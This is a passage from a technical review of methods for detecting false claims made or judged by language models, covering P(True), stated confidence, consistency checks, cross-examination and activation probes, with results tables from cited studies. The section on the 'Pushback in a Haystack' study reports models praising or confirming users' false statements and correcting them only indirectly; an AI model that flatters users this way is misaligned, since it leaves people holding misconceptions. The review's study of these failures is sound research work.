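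Answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than the model's answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. This is useful for deciding whether to trust an accepted answer, but it doesn't show how many errors the model accepts. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the model accepts all 60 along with 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Accuracy is 75% among accepted answers, compared with 60% overall, but the check has missed half of the errors.

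Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge answers from models of other sizes, and answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. A model may have trouble spotting its own mistakes because they are the ones it finds plausible. Testing a model on errors written by a person or a weaker model could therefore overestimate how many of its own errors it would catch.

The model judged an answer more accurately when it first saw five of its own sampled answers to the question, including the one being judged. If the question was who the third president was, it might see Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington, then judge whether "Monroe" is right. This significantly improved performance on the three short-answer tasks, with smaller gains on word problems and programs. The method combines self-assessment with a consistency check, so it should help less when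 the model gives the same wrong answer five times.

To use this version on a finished claim, a tester must first turn the claim into a question, and the choice of question affects which errors the samples can reveal. For "Google founded YouTube", asking "Who founded YouTube?" may produce the name Chad Hurley, which contradicts the claim. Asking "Which video site is Google connected with?" would produce "YouTube" every time and make the claim look better supported than it is.

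Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. They tested only five tasks of this kind, and their analysis does not separate the truth from "what humans say", so a high P(True) for the story about Edison and the light bulb may reflect only what people usually write.

They also worked mainly with models trained only to predict text, and warned that models with further training would be less well calibrated. In a small experiment with an assistant trained on human feedback, the probabilities for multiple-choice answers were badly calibrated. Dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed this on three tests. For a question with two options, that turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. This rescaling keeps the probabilities in the same order, so AUROC stays the same.

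The same paper also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 for P(IK) on TriviaQA. This isn't a result for P(True), because P(IK) rates the question before there is an answer. "Who founded YouTube?" therefore gets the same score whether the claim being tested names Hurley or Google.

### Confidence stated in words

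A tester can also ask the model to state how confident it is, for example as a percentage or a number from 1 to 10. Researchers call this verbalised confidence. Unlike P(True), it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

Verbalised confidence and P(True) can differ for the same claim. If a model gives "True" a probability of 0.55 and "False" 0.45, P(True) shows that the decision was close. To state its confidence, the model generates a number as text, and nothing ensures that this number will be near 55%. It could write "90%" because that is a common answer to such questions.

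Stated numbers are also coarse. If a model rates eight of ten claims at 9 out of 10, a tester can't rank those eight against each other. P(True) can take any value between 0 and 1, so even small differences can help rank claims.

### Mahaut and colleagues' test on triples

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compares both kinds of question with other signals on claims about named entities. It uses T-REx, a set of about 34,000 triples from Wikipedia, such as (Victor Hugo, was born in, France). Each true statement is paired with a false one in which a random object from the same relation replaces the original, so "Victor Hugo was born in France" becomes "Victor Hugo was born in China". Drawing from the same relation keeps the grammar correct and ensures that a country replaces a country.

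They set aside 80% of the statements for training a probe and tested on the rest, about 6,800 true statements and as many false ones. They scored each statement in four ways:

- Average likelihood is the mean log-probability of the statement's tokens.
- Stated confidence is the number the model writes when asked how confident it is, from 1 to 10, that the statement is correct.
- The probability of "Yes" is the model's log-probability for that word when asked whether the statement is true, with "Yes", "No" and "Maybe" as the suggested answers. This is a close relative of P(True).
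- The probe is a small three-layer network that reads the activations at the model's 24th layer.

The eight models came from the Falcon and Mistral families. The Falcon models had 7 or 40 billion parameters, and the Mistral models were Mistral 7B and Mixtral, which has 46.7 billion. Each size came in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

The probe did best, with an AUPRC between 0.87 and 0.96 on the seven models for which the paper gives enough figures to calculate it. Guessing would give 0.5, because half of the statements are true. Average likelihood scored about 0.3 lower than the probe on average, or near 0.63. Stated confidence came close to the probe only on Mistral 7B Instruct. In every other case, stated confidence and the probability of "Yes" were at least 0.1 below the probe. On base models, both were worse than average likelihood.

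The probe had an advantage because it was trained on about 54,000 labelled statements of the same kind, while the other methods had no training. To see how much this mattered, Mahaut and colleagues turned questions from another dataset, PopQA, into true and false statements and scored them with the same probes. The table shows the results. It also shows the rank correlation between a model's scores for the same statements in English and in translation, where 1 means that both sets of scores put the statements in the same order.

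| Model | Probe AUPRC, T-REx | Probe AUPRC, PopQA | Correlation, English and French | Correlation, English and Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Mixtral | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
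| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The drop on PopQA ranges from 0.15 to 0.31, so a good part of the probe's lead depends on training data that resembles the test.

The results for stated confidence are also less certain than they look. An appendix gives precision at fixed levels of recall, this time for finding true statements. Stated confidence has a precision of about 0.32 with every model, including Mistral 7B Instruct. But when half of the statements are true, precision at 90% recall must be at least 0.47, even if every false statement is accepted. The appendix values would make sense if about a third of the statements were true, but then stated confidence would be no better than guessing with any model, which contradicts the main result for Mistral 7B Instruct.

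Mahaut and colleagues found that instruction training always helped the two methods that ask the model a question. Srey and colleagues found the opposite for normalised P(True). Differences in scoring may explain some of this disagreement. A base model often continues a question with something other than "Yes" or "No", which lowers the raw probability of "Yes" for reasons unrelated to truth. Normalising removes much of this effect. The studies also used different models and statements, so this explanation is only a guess.

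#### The same fact in other words

Mahaut and colleagues also checked whether rewording the statements changes the scores. They had Mixtral write ten paraphrases of each statement and kept those that an NLI model judged equivalent, about eight per statement. For example, "Michie Mee is a actress by profession" became "Acting is the profession of Michie Mee". Replacing every statement in the test with a paraphrase hardly changed the AUPRC of any method.

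The scores for individual facts were much less stable. For many facts, the probe's score barely moved, but for many others it varied strongly, with standard deviations across paraphrases of up to about 0.5 in all but a few cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 means that about half of the wordings score near 0 and half near 1. For the least stable facts, a user who checks only one wording could get either verdict. The average stays the same because rewording raises some scores and lowers others. Mahaut and colleagues measured this only for the probe, so the figures don't show how much answers to a direct question would vary.

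Translation had a larger effect. Without retraining, the probes trained on English had an AUPRC of 0.73 to 0.91 on French statements and 0.61 to 0.91 on Polish ones. Stated confidence and the probability of "Yes" transferred less well, and with Mistral models they did no better than chance. The larger models ranked statements in a similar order across languages, but the correlation with Polish was only 0.35 for Falcon 7B Instruct.

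#### What the false statements leave out

All of the false statements in this test are entity errors, and random replacement makes many of them easy to reject. A model could reject "Victor Hugo was born in China" because Hugo has little to do with China, without knowing where he was born. "Victor Hugo died in Besançon" is harder to reject because he was born there, though he died in Paris. A model that has learned only that Hugo and Besançon are associated would reject the first statement and might accept the second. The T-REx test contains no set of false statements like the second one, so even an AUPRC of 0.96 is little evidence that a model can detect relation errors.

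### Do models judge true claims better than false ones?

A single average can hide a large difference between a model's accuracy on true claims and on false ones. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, measured the two separately. Models wrote biographies, and the researchers split these into claims and compared them with evidence. They defined two rates:

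- Self-Known is the share of supported claims that the model judges correct.
- Self-Unknown is the share of unsupported claims that the model judges incorrect.

For an error detector, Self-Unknown is recall, and one minus Self-Known is the false positive rate. Both should be as high as possible.

Tu and colleagues tried three prompts on 183 biographies by ChatGPT that people had already labelled. In one, they asked ChatGPT whether a claim was true or false. In another, they rewrote the claim as a question and a proposed answer, as in P(True), and offered the options "True" and "False". These two prompts gave similar results. When they added the option "None of the above" in the third, ChatGPT stopped judging many of the supported claims true but still accepted almost all the unsupported claims it had accepted before.

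Tu and colleagues prefer the prompt with the extra option because they think it measures the model's knowledge more accurately. But the option makes a detector worse, because it adds false alarms and catches hardly any more errors. With that prompt, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus had an average Self-Known rate of about 50%. If 10 of 100 claims are false, a detector with this rate flags 45 of the 90 true ones. Even if it also catches all 10 errors, its precision is 10/55, or 18%.

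The paper also derives a formula that seems to say that catching errors is bad. Let f be the share of claims that are true, K the Self-Known rate and U the Self-Unknown rate. The model accepts Kf of the claims correctly and (1 − U)(1 − f) by mistake. Tu and colleagues assume that the total share it accepts equals the share that is true:

f = Kf + (1 − U)(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − U) / (2 − U − K)

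The Self-Unknown rate, U, is the share of false claims the model catches, so a detector should have a U close to 1. The paper instead treats a U well above zero as a weakness, and in its formula a higher U goes with a lower f. The formula depends entirely on the assumption about acceptance. For a perfect detector, where K and U are both 1, it gives 0/0, because such a detector accepts exactly the true claims, however many there are. The formula may help to estimate how accurate a text is, but it gives no reason to prefer a model with a low U.

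#### Claims from AI-written news

In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) give exact numbers for both kinds of claim. They asked GPT-4o and GLM-4, a Chinese model, to write news reports from prompts that contained something false, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts or the wrong date for a tennis final. They extracted the checkable claims by hand, rewrote them to make sense on their own, and fact-checked them with web searches. They then asked each model, without search access, whether the claims were accurate.

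These are GPT-4o's verdicts on 697 claims from its own reports:

| Verdict | 165 true claims | 532 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 143 (87%) | 206 (39%) |
| Wrong | 4 (2%) | 29 (5%) |
| None | 18 (11%) | 297 (56%) |

GPT-4o gave a faulty reason for five of the 206 correct verdicts on false claims. GLM-4 showed a similar gap on its own reports, correctly judging 83% of true claims and 47% of false ones.

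GPT-4o was far more accurate on true claims than on false ones, but it called only 5% of the false claims true and gave no verdict on more than half. A detector's measured performance therefore depends heavily on how the tester treats a missing verdict. The last column below applies the same error rates to material in which 10% of claims are false, which is closer to ordinary output than the 76% in this test.

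| What the tester flags | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision with 10% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only claims judged false | 39% | 2% | 98% | 64% |
| Claims judged false or left without a verdict | 95% | 13% | 96% | 44% |

Treating a missing verdict as a warning catches almost every error, but in ordinary material more than half of the flagged claims would be true. A study that excluded claims without a verdict would make GPT-4o look much more accurate, since it was right on 206 (88%) of the 235 false claims it gave a verdict on.

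The gap between true and false claims may also have causes other than falsehood. Many of the false claims describe invented or recent local events, such as a free rave in Watertown, Massachusetts, that are unlikely to appear in a model's training data. GPT-4o failed to give a correct verdict with a sound reason on 80% of claims from local news, compared with 39% of claims from national and international news. It would probably reach a verdict more often on claims like "Google founded YouTube", because both companies' histories are well documented. To isolate the effect of falsehood, a tester would need true and false claims about the same well-known subjects.

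Yao and colleagues also added Google search results to the prompt. GPT-4o then judged 72% of false claims correctly, up from 39%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 87% to 68%. They attribute many of the mistakes to irrelevant search results, so outside evidence doesn't automatically make a verdict reliable.

### Replacing one question with many

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence that models tend to stand by false claims. It compared several ways of checking claims that ChatGPT had made in answer to factual questions. One was a short question, abbreviated AYS for "Are you sure?", which caught between 18% and 36% of the false claims, depending on the dataset, so ChatGPT stood by most of its errors.

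Cohen and colleagues proposed cross-examination as an alternative. It uses two roles, an examiner and an examinee, and the same model can play both with different prompts:

1. The examiner receives the claim and writes questions about it. The examinee, which made the claim, answers them.
2. The examiner reads the answers and decides whether it needs to ask more. This can continue for up to five rounds.
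3. The examiner concludes that the claim is correct or incorrect. If it gives neither answer, the procedure counts the claim as rejected.

In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When asked who the Greek god of marriage is, it answers "Hymenaeus", and it describes Hera as the goddess of marriage and the wife of Zeus. After a further question about Hymenaeus, the examiner concludes that the claim is wrong.

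The table compares the short question with a version of cross-examination that takes a majority vote over repeated examinations. ChatGPT is both the examiner and the model being examined. LAMA and PopQA consist of facts built from triples, TriviaQA of trivia questions, and Natural Questions of real user queries.

| Dataset | Claims that are false | Recall, "Are you sure?" | Recall, cross-examination | Precision, "Are you sure?" | Precision, cross-examination |
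|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19.1% | 25.2% | 75.8% | 82.3% | 86.6% |
| TriviaQA | 22.8% | 17.9% | 80.8% | 79.9% | 84.5% |
| Natural Questions | 46.7% | 29.1% | 76.1% | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| PopQA | 54.4% | 35.7% | 84.0% | 78.4% | 87.0% |

Cross-examination catches two to five times as many errors as the short question, at similar precision. In 1,000 claims from LAMA, about 191 are false. The short question would catch 48 of them and raise about 10 false alarms, while cross-examination would catch 145 and raise about 22. Another baseline, IDK ("I don't know"), caught 52% to 67% of the errors, but on two datasets about half of its warnings were false alarms.

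A likely reason for the gain is that open questions require the model to state facts instead of confirming them. "Did Google found YouTube?" contains the false relation, so the model only has to answer yes. "Who founded YouTube?" requires a name, and "How did Google come to own YouTube?" prompts a description of the takeover. Either answer gives the examiner information that conflicts with the claim. For a role swap such as "YouTube acquired Google", the examiner could ask which company owns the other.

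It is still unclear whether this method works as well for relation errors. Each claim in these datasets answers a question that asks for a missing name or value, so most of the errors are probably wrong entities. The method also has fewer inconsistencies to find when the model has learned the wrong fact and repeats it under questioning. It takes much more computation than asking a single question, since each round requires several calls to the model and the majority vote repeats the whole examination.

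The 2023 version of ChatGPT was also much weaker than current models. Tu and colleagues and Yao and colleagues tested later models on the models' own claims, but those models also date from 2024 or earlier. A newer model might answer the short question better, in which case cross-examination would add less.

### Whether a model corrects an error without being asked for a verdict

In ordinary use, people usually mention a statement while asking a model for something else, and rarely ask whether it is true. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct false statements mentioned this way. The statements came from the user, so the study measures how models respond to other people's errors rather than their own.

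The researchers turned 179 multiple-choice questions into 2,685 false statements and 895 true ones across English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. They put the statements into three kinds of request. One asked whether the statement was true. In another, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms or study resources related to it. In the third, a professor asked for relevant academic papers.

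They then labelled phrases within each response, because a single label for the whole response would hide mixed messages. The labels covered two kinds of pushback and two kinds of affirmation:

| Type of phrase | Example |
|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | "is false" |
| Indirect pushback | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" |
| Praise | "excellent and insightful" |
| Confirmation | "validates your finding" |

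Gemini 3.5 Flash did most of the labelling. Its agreement with native speakers (kappa) was between 0.67 and 0.78, compared with 0.80 or above among native speakers.

Models pushed back less when the user wanted resources than when the user asked for a verdict. The drop was smallest for the two Qwen 3.5 models. Across languages and models, 65.3% of responses to the student and the professor contained some pushback. Typically, fewer than half of those explicitly refuted the statement, and in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba most pushed back only indirectly. Models were also less likely to challenge a statement attributed to a textbook than one attributed to a friend.

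Many responses also contradicted themselves. Pushback and affirmation appeared together in 29.4% of responses to the student and the professor, and in 60.1% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models tended to put the affirmation first. In a study with 300 people, the researchers found that such responses may fail to correct a misconception and readers may take a response containing pushback as neutral or even as agreement.

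A tester who grades free-text answers has to decide how much doubt counts as detecting an error. If any doubt counts, the model gets credit for writing that a claim "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification", although a reader might not notice the correction. If only explicit refutations count, the model gets no credit for errors it partly challenged. Asking the model directly whether the claim is true, with a fixed set of answers, avoids much of this ambiguity. But a model that scores well on that question may still fail to point out the same error when a student mentions it in passing.

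## Do repeated answers or internal activations catch errors the model states with confidence?

A model that doesn't know who bought the restaurant guide Zagat may name Google in one answer and Yelp in the next. A consistency check flags such disagreement as a possible error. Unlike self-assessment, it doesn't require the model to judge its own claim accurately. But if the model names Yelp every time, the check misses the error. A probe could still catch it, because a probe reads the model's internal activations instead of comparing answers.

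### Comparing a claim with fresh answers

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is one of the best-known consistency checks. The tester keeps the model's original response and uses random sampling to generate several more responses to the same prompt. For each sentence of the original, the method measures how well each new response supports it and averages the results.

An NLI model, the kind of classifier that CCP uses to compare words, can measure how well a new response supports a sentence. The score is the probability that the response entails the sentence, divided by the combined probability of entailment and contradiction. Because this leaves out the probability that the response is neutral, the score can be high even when the response doesn't support the sentence. For example, if a new response never mentions Zagat, the NLI model might assign 0.08 to entailment, 0.02 to contradiction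 and 0.90 to neutral, which gives a score of 0.80.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in the same year, measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Google" and "Google bought it" form one group.
3. Let p(c) be the share of answers in group c, and compute the entropy over the groups.

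Semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over every group c

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times which company acquired Zagat in 2011. Six answers name Google, three name Yelp and one names Tripadvisor. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so the six Google answers count as the same answer even if their wording differs. If they came in three wordings, two answers each, counting each wording separately would raise the entropy to 1.56.

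The two methods give different information about a finished claim. (The numbers below are invented, and the third column assumes that an answer either supports a claim fully or not at all.)

| Claim | True? | Share of answers that don't support it | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google acquired Zagat | yes | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Yelp acquired Zagat | no | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| Tripadvisor acquired Zagat | no | 0.9 | 0.90 |

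Like P(IK), semantic entropy scores the question, so all three claims get the same score. Comparing each claim with the answers ranks the true claim first. To check a claim from a newspaper, or to compare true and false versions of a claim, a tester therefore needs a method that includes the claim in the comparison.

### Checking single claims in a long text

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and two responses can agree on most of them while disagreeing on a date. Newer methods therefore split a response into claims and score each one. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared three ways of doing this:

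- Claim against response measures whether each of ten newly sampled responses entails the claim.
- Graph-based scoring collects all the claims from all the responses, links each claim to the responses that entail it, and gives higher scores to claims with a more central position in this network.
- Claim questions turn the claim into a question, ask the model that question six times and measure whether the answers agree.

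They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 500 biographies and on 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia. The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models. It uses the best-scoring version of each method in each case, which slightly overstates how well all three methods perform.

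| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against response | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph-based scoring | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Claim questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Comparing claims directly with responses works about as well as building a network and takes less computation. The plain probability of entailment did better than the version that ignores neutral responses in all ten combinations of model and dataset. This makes sense if invented details tend not to recur, because plain entailment counts a response that omits the claim as evidence against it. Taking more than five extra samples improved results very little.

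Claim questions did worse than asking the model to state its confidence. One reason is that many claims don't lead to a question with a single right answer. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". She is also a comedian and a writer, so a model can give different correct answers to "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but reveals the answer.

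Another weakness of the scoring formula is that it compares the answers only with one another, not with the claim. Suppose a model writes "Google founded YouTube" in a long text but answers "Chad Hurley" every time someone asks who founded YouTube. The claim gets a high confidence score because the answers agree, even though every answer contradicts it.

*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) uses questions in a way that avoids this. Sampling long texts can miss errors because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. In the paper's example, a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a whole career to match. Several sampled biographies repeat the mistake and look consistent, but the answers vary when the researchers ask about the profession in a separate session.

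IUQ samples five long responses and splits them into claims. The model writes up to three short questions about each claim and answers each question three times without seeing the long response. It then estimates what percentage of the answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. IUQ combines this estimate with the share of long responses that support the claim. Contradictions also lower the model's confidence in later claims.

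The printed formula multiplies a score that is high for well-supported claims by one that is high for contradicted claims. It would give zero to any claim with no support or no contradictions, so the implementation probably differs.

Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 biographies and on 50 topics from LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed facts. These are the average AUROC values:

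| Method | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |
| Share of long responses that support the claim | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Entropy of the short answers alone | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| CCP (five models, without GPT-4o) | 0.651 | 0.533 |

The questions add 0.031 on biographies and 0.017 on LongFact, though with GPT-4o the gain on biographies is only 0.016. IUQ also uses about 47% more tokens than a graph-based method. The entropy of the short answers performs much worse than IUQ, which fits the poor results Bouchard and colleagues found for claim questions. The useful information seems to come from comparing the answers with the claim, not from measuring how uncertain the answers are.

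Removing claims with low consistency scores can make a text more accurate even when the scores are too weak to identify each error. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this removed about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones.

### Errors that the model repeats

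All these methods assume that a model is less consistent when it is wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies "self-consistent errors", which break this assumption.

They first recorded each model's answer to a question, with the model always picking the most probable token. If that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, which keeps randomness fairly low. They then used a natural language inference (NLI) model to check whether the answers meant the same thing. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers did, and inconsistent otherwise.

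This rule is strict, and which errors count as consistent depends on the number of samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance that all 15 samples repeat it is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. Many errors classed as inconsistent are therefore still quite stable, and a tester who takes only five samples will often see no disagreement.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

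As a result, self-consistent errors make up a growing share of the total. For example, if a small model makes 400 self-consistent errors and 1,200 inconsistent ones, a check that catches only inconsistent errors can find at most 75% of all errors. If a larger model makes 400 of each, the limit falls to 50%, even though the larger model answers more questions correctly. The study tested models from 2024, so it can't show whether the pattern continues in today's much stronger systems.

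#### How far each detector falls

Tan and colleagues compared the detectors on separate test sets for the two types of error, each paired with an equal number of correct answers. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The probes were small neural networks that took the activations at the last token of the answer as input. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models and both sets of questions.

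| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

Semantic entropy is the best training-free method on inconsistent errors but does slightly worse than guessing on self-consistent ones. Much of this drop follows from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. They chose self-consistent errors because the model's repeated answers agreed, so semantic entropy is almost always near zero for them, while correct answers sometimes vary. The same selection makes semantic entropy look unusually good on inconsistent errors. The result confirms that the method can't detect self-consistent errors, but the size of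 the drop is weak evidence of how it would perform on an ordinary mixture of errors.

The drops for the other three detectors are more informative because those detectors don't measure agreement. A model tends to give a repeated answer a high probability, so token probability predictably does little better than chance. P(True) loses less accuracy and reaches 0.75 on TriviaQA with two of the four models, so asking a model about its answer can reveal some errors that it would keep repeating. Probes do best, but their accuracy also drops on self-consistent errors, which suggests that the model's activations for these errors partly resemble those for correct answers.

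#### Adding a second model

Different models often have different false beliefs. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors and found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. They therefore gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two scores:

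combined score = (1 − λ) × (score from first model) + λ × (score from second model)

They chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, using separate validation data. On self-consistent errors, the method raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other question set and from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same set. The second model only has to read the answer once, so the method takes less computation than sampling many answers from both models.

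Part of the gain may come from using a larger model that knows more. The next table shows the scores Tan and colleagues got with different second models on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors in science. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe scored 0.825.

| Second model | Weight λ | Second model's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
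| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gives the original model zero weight. Size clearly matters here. But adding Llama-3.2-3B still improves the result, even though it is smaller than the original model and its probe does worse on its own. This suggests that the two models make partly different mistakes.

A second model is less likely to catch popular misconceptions. Two models trained on similar text may both accept, for example, that Edison invented the light bulb. The 9.6% overlap comes from one pair of models on trivia and science questions, so a tester should measure it again for the type of error under study.

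### Missing knowledge and wrong knowledge

A model may give different answers because it never learned the fact, or repeat one wrong answer because it learned something false. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, make this distinction part of a wider account of why models give wrong answers. They describe four situations:

- With missing knowledge, the model has no strong preference for the right answer, even when it interprets the question correctly.
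- With wrong knowledge, it strongly prefers a false answer. Such an error can be confident and self-consistent, so they recommend comparing the answer with outside evidence.
- With distraction, the model knows the fact, but some words in the question lead it to another answer.
- With unstable reasoning, several lines of reasoning are about equally likely, so small random changes can alter the answer.

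Tong and colleagues illustrate distraction with a question that asks whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model links the record label more strongly with Clapton, and that this link outweighs the information that rules him out. Such a model could repeat its error every time even if it has the relevant knowledge.

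They estimated how common each situation is by testing what Llama-3.1-8B knew and, separately, examining its repeated answers. The table shows their results for TriviaQA and for ScientistQA, which asks which of two scientists fits a description. It also includes AUROC for two consistency checks.

| | TriviaQA | ScientistQA |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from wrong knowledge | 47.6% | 5.4% |
| Errors from missing knowledge | 37.4% | 43.0% |
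| Errors from distraction | 11.2% | 34.7% |
| Errors from unstable reasoning | 2.4% | 15.3% |
| AUROC, SelfCheckGPT | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Consistency checks do better on TriviaQA than on ScientistQA, the opposite of what we'd expect if wrong knowledge were the main reason they fail. Distraction could explain some of this, because it can also produce confident errors and is more common in ScientistQA. The format may matter too, since a model with no knowledge of either scientist may still give the same name each time, whereas an open question allows many different guesses. Tong and colleagues also used different rules to assign errors to categories on each benchmark, and warn that the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The four categories help explain individual failures, but a tester can't yet use them to predict which detector will work on a new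 set of claims.

To detect errors caused by distraction, Tong and colleagues propose finding the words in the question that most affect the model's preference between two answers, removing them, and measuring how the preference changes. In the example, removing "Warner Bros. Records" may allow the model to use what it has learned about the All-Stars. Their detector, a classifier trained on these changes, reached an AUROC of 0.91 on ScientistQA questions whose relevant facts Llama-3.1-8B had demonstrably learned, compared with 0.59 for SelfCheckGPT. On a slightly different test set, withholding the competing answer from the detector lowered its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87. The detector can therefore catch some confident errors without outside evidence, provided that the model has learned the correct fact.

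### Reading errors from activations in long text

The probes discussed so far classify short answers or single statements. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find wrong names, dates, citations and similar details while a model writes a long response.

Obeso and colleagues needed many labelled examples, so they used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to check other models' responses. It picked out the entities in each response and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They counted the last two as hallucinated. Labelling one response cost about $0.70. They trained the main probes on about 25,000 responses from five models.

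A linear probe multiplies each number in a token's activations by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations at token i, from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. This suits phrases like "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. Because the model already computes the activations, the probe adds almost no computation.

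Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version that uses LoRA, which adjusts a model by adding a small number of trainable parameters to its layers. A LoRA probe reads the activations and also changes them to make errors easier to detect. This can alter what the model writes, but in tests with Llama-3.1-8B, a penalty for changing the output kept the effect very small and hardly reduced accuracy.

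The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. HealthBench consists of medical questions that the researchers kept out of the training data. The recall figures are for a false positive rate of 10%.

| Method | AUROC, LongFact | Recall, LongFact | AUROC, HealthBench | Recall, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 24% |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
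| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

The researchers computed semantic entropy by cutting the text just before the entity, sampling ten continuations and grouping them by meaning. Everything the model has already written, including any earlier mistake, stays in the context, which is the problem Fan and colleagues tried to avoid by asking questions in a separate session. The comparison also favours the probes because only they learned from labelled examples. Still, the probes did equally well on medical questions, so they must have learned more than the topics in their training data.

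The LoRA probe's recall of about 70% at a 10% false positive rate is better than any other method's, but it still misses many errors and flags many correct entities. If 10 of 100 entities are wrong, the probe catches about 7 of them and also flags 9 of the 90 correct ones, so fewer than half of the entities it flags are wrong.

Obeso and colleagues tried using the probe to stop a model before it gives a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted 76.1% of questions and got 27.9% of those right. When the probe could stop an answer, the model attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. Wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from about 21% to 10%.

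#### How good the labels are

The researchers checked Claude's labels in two main ways. First, a person searched the web and labelled 50 entities without seeing Claude's labels, and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With only 50 entities, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%.

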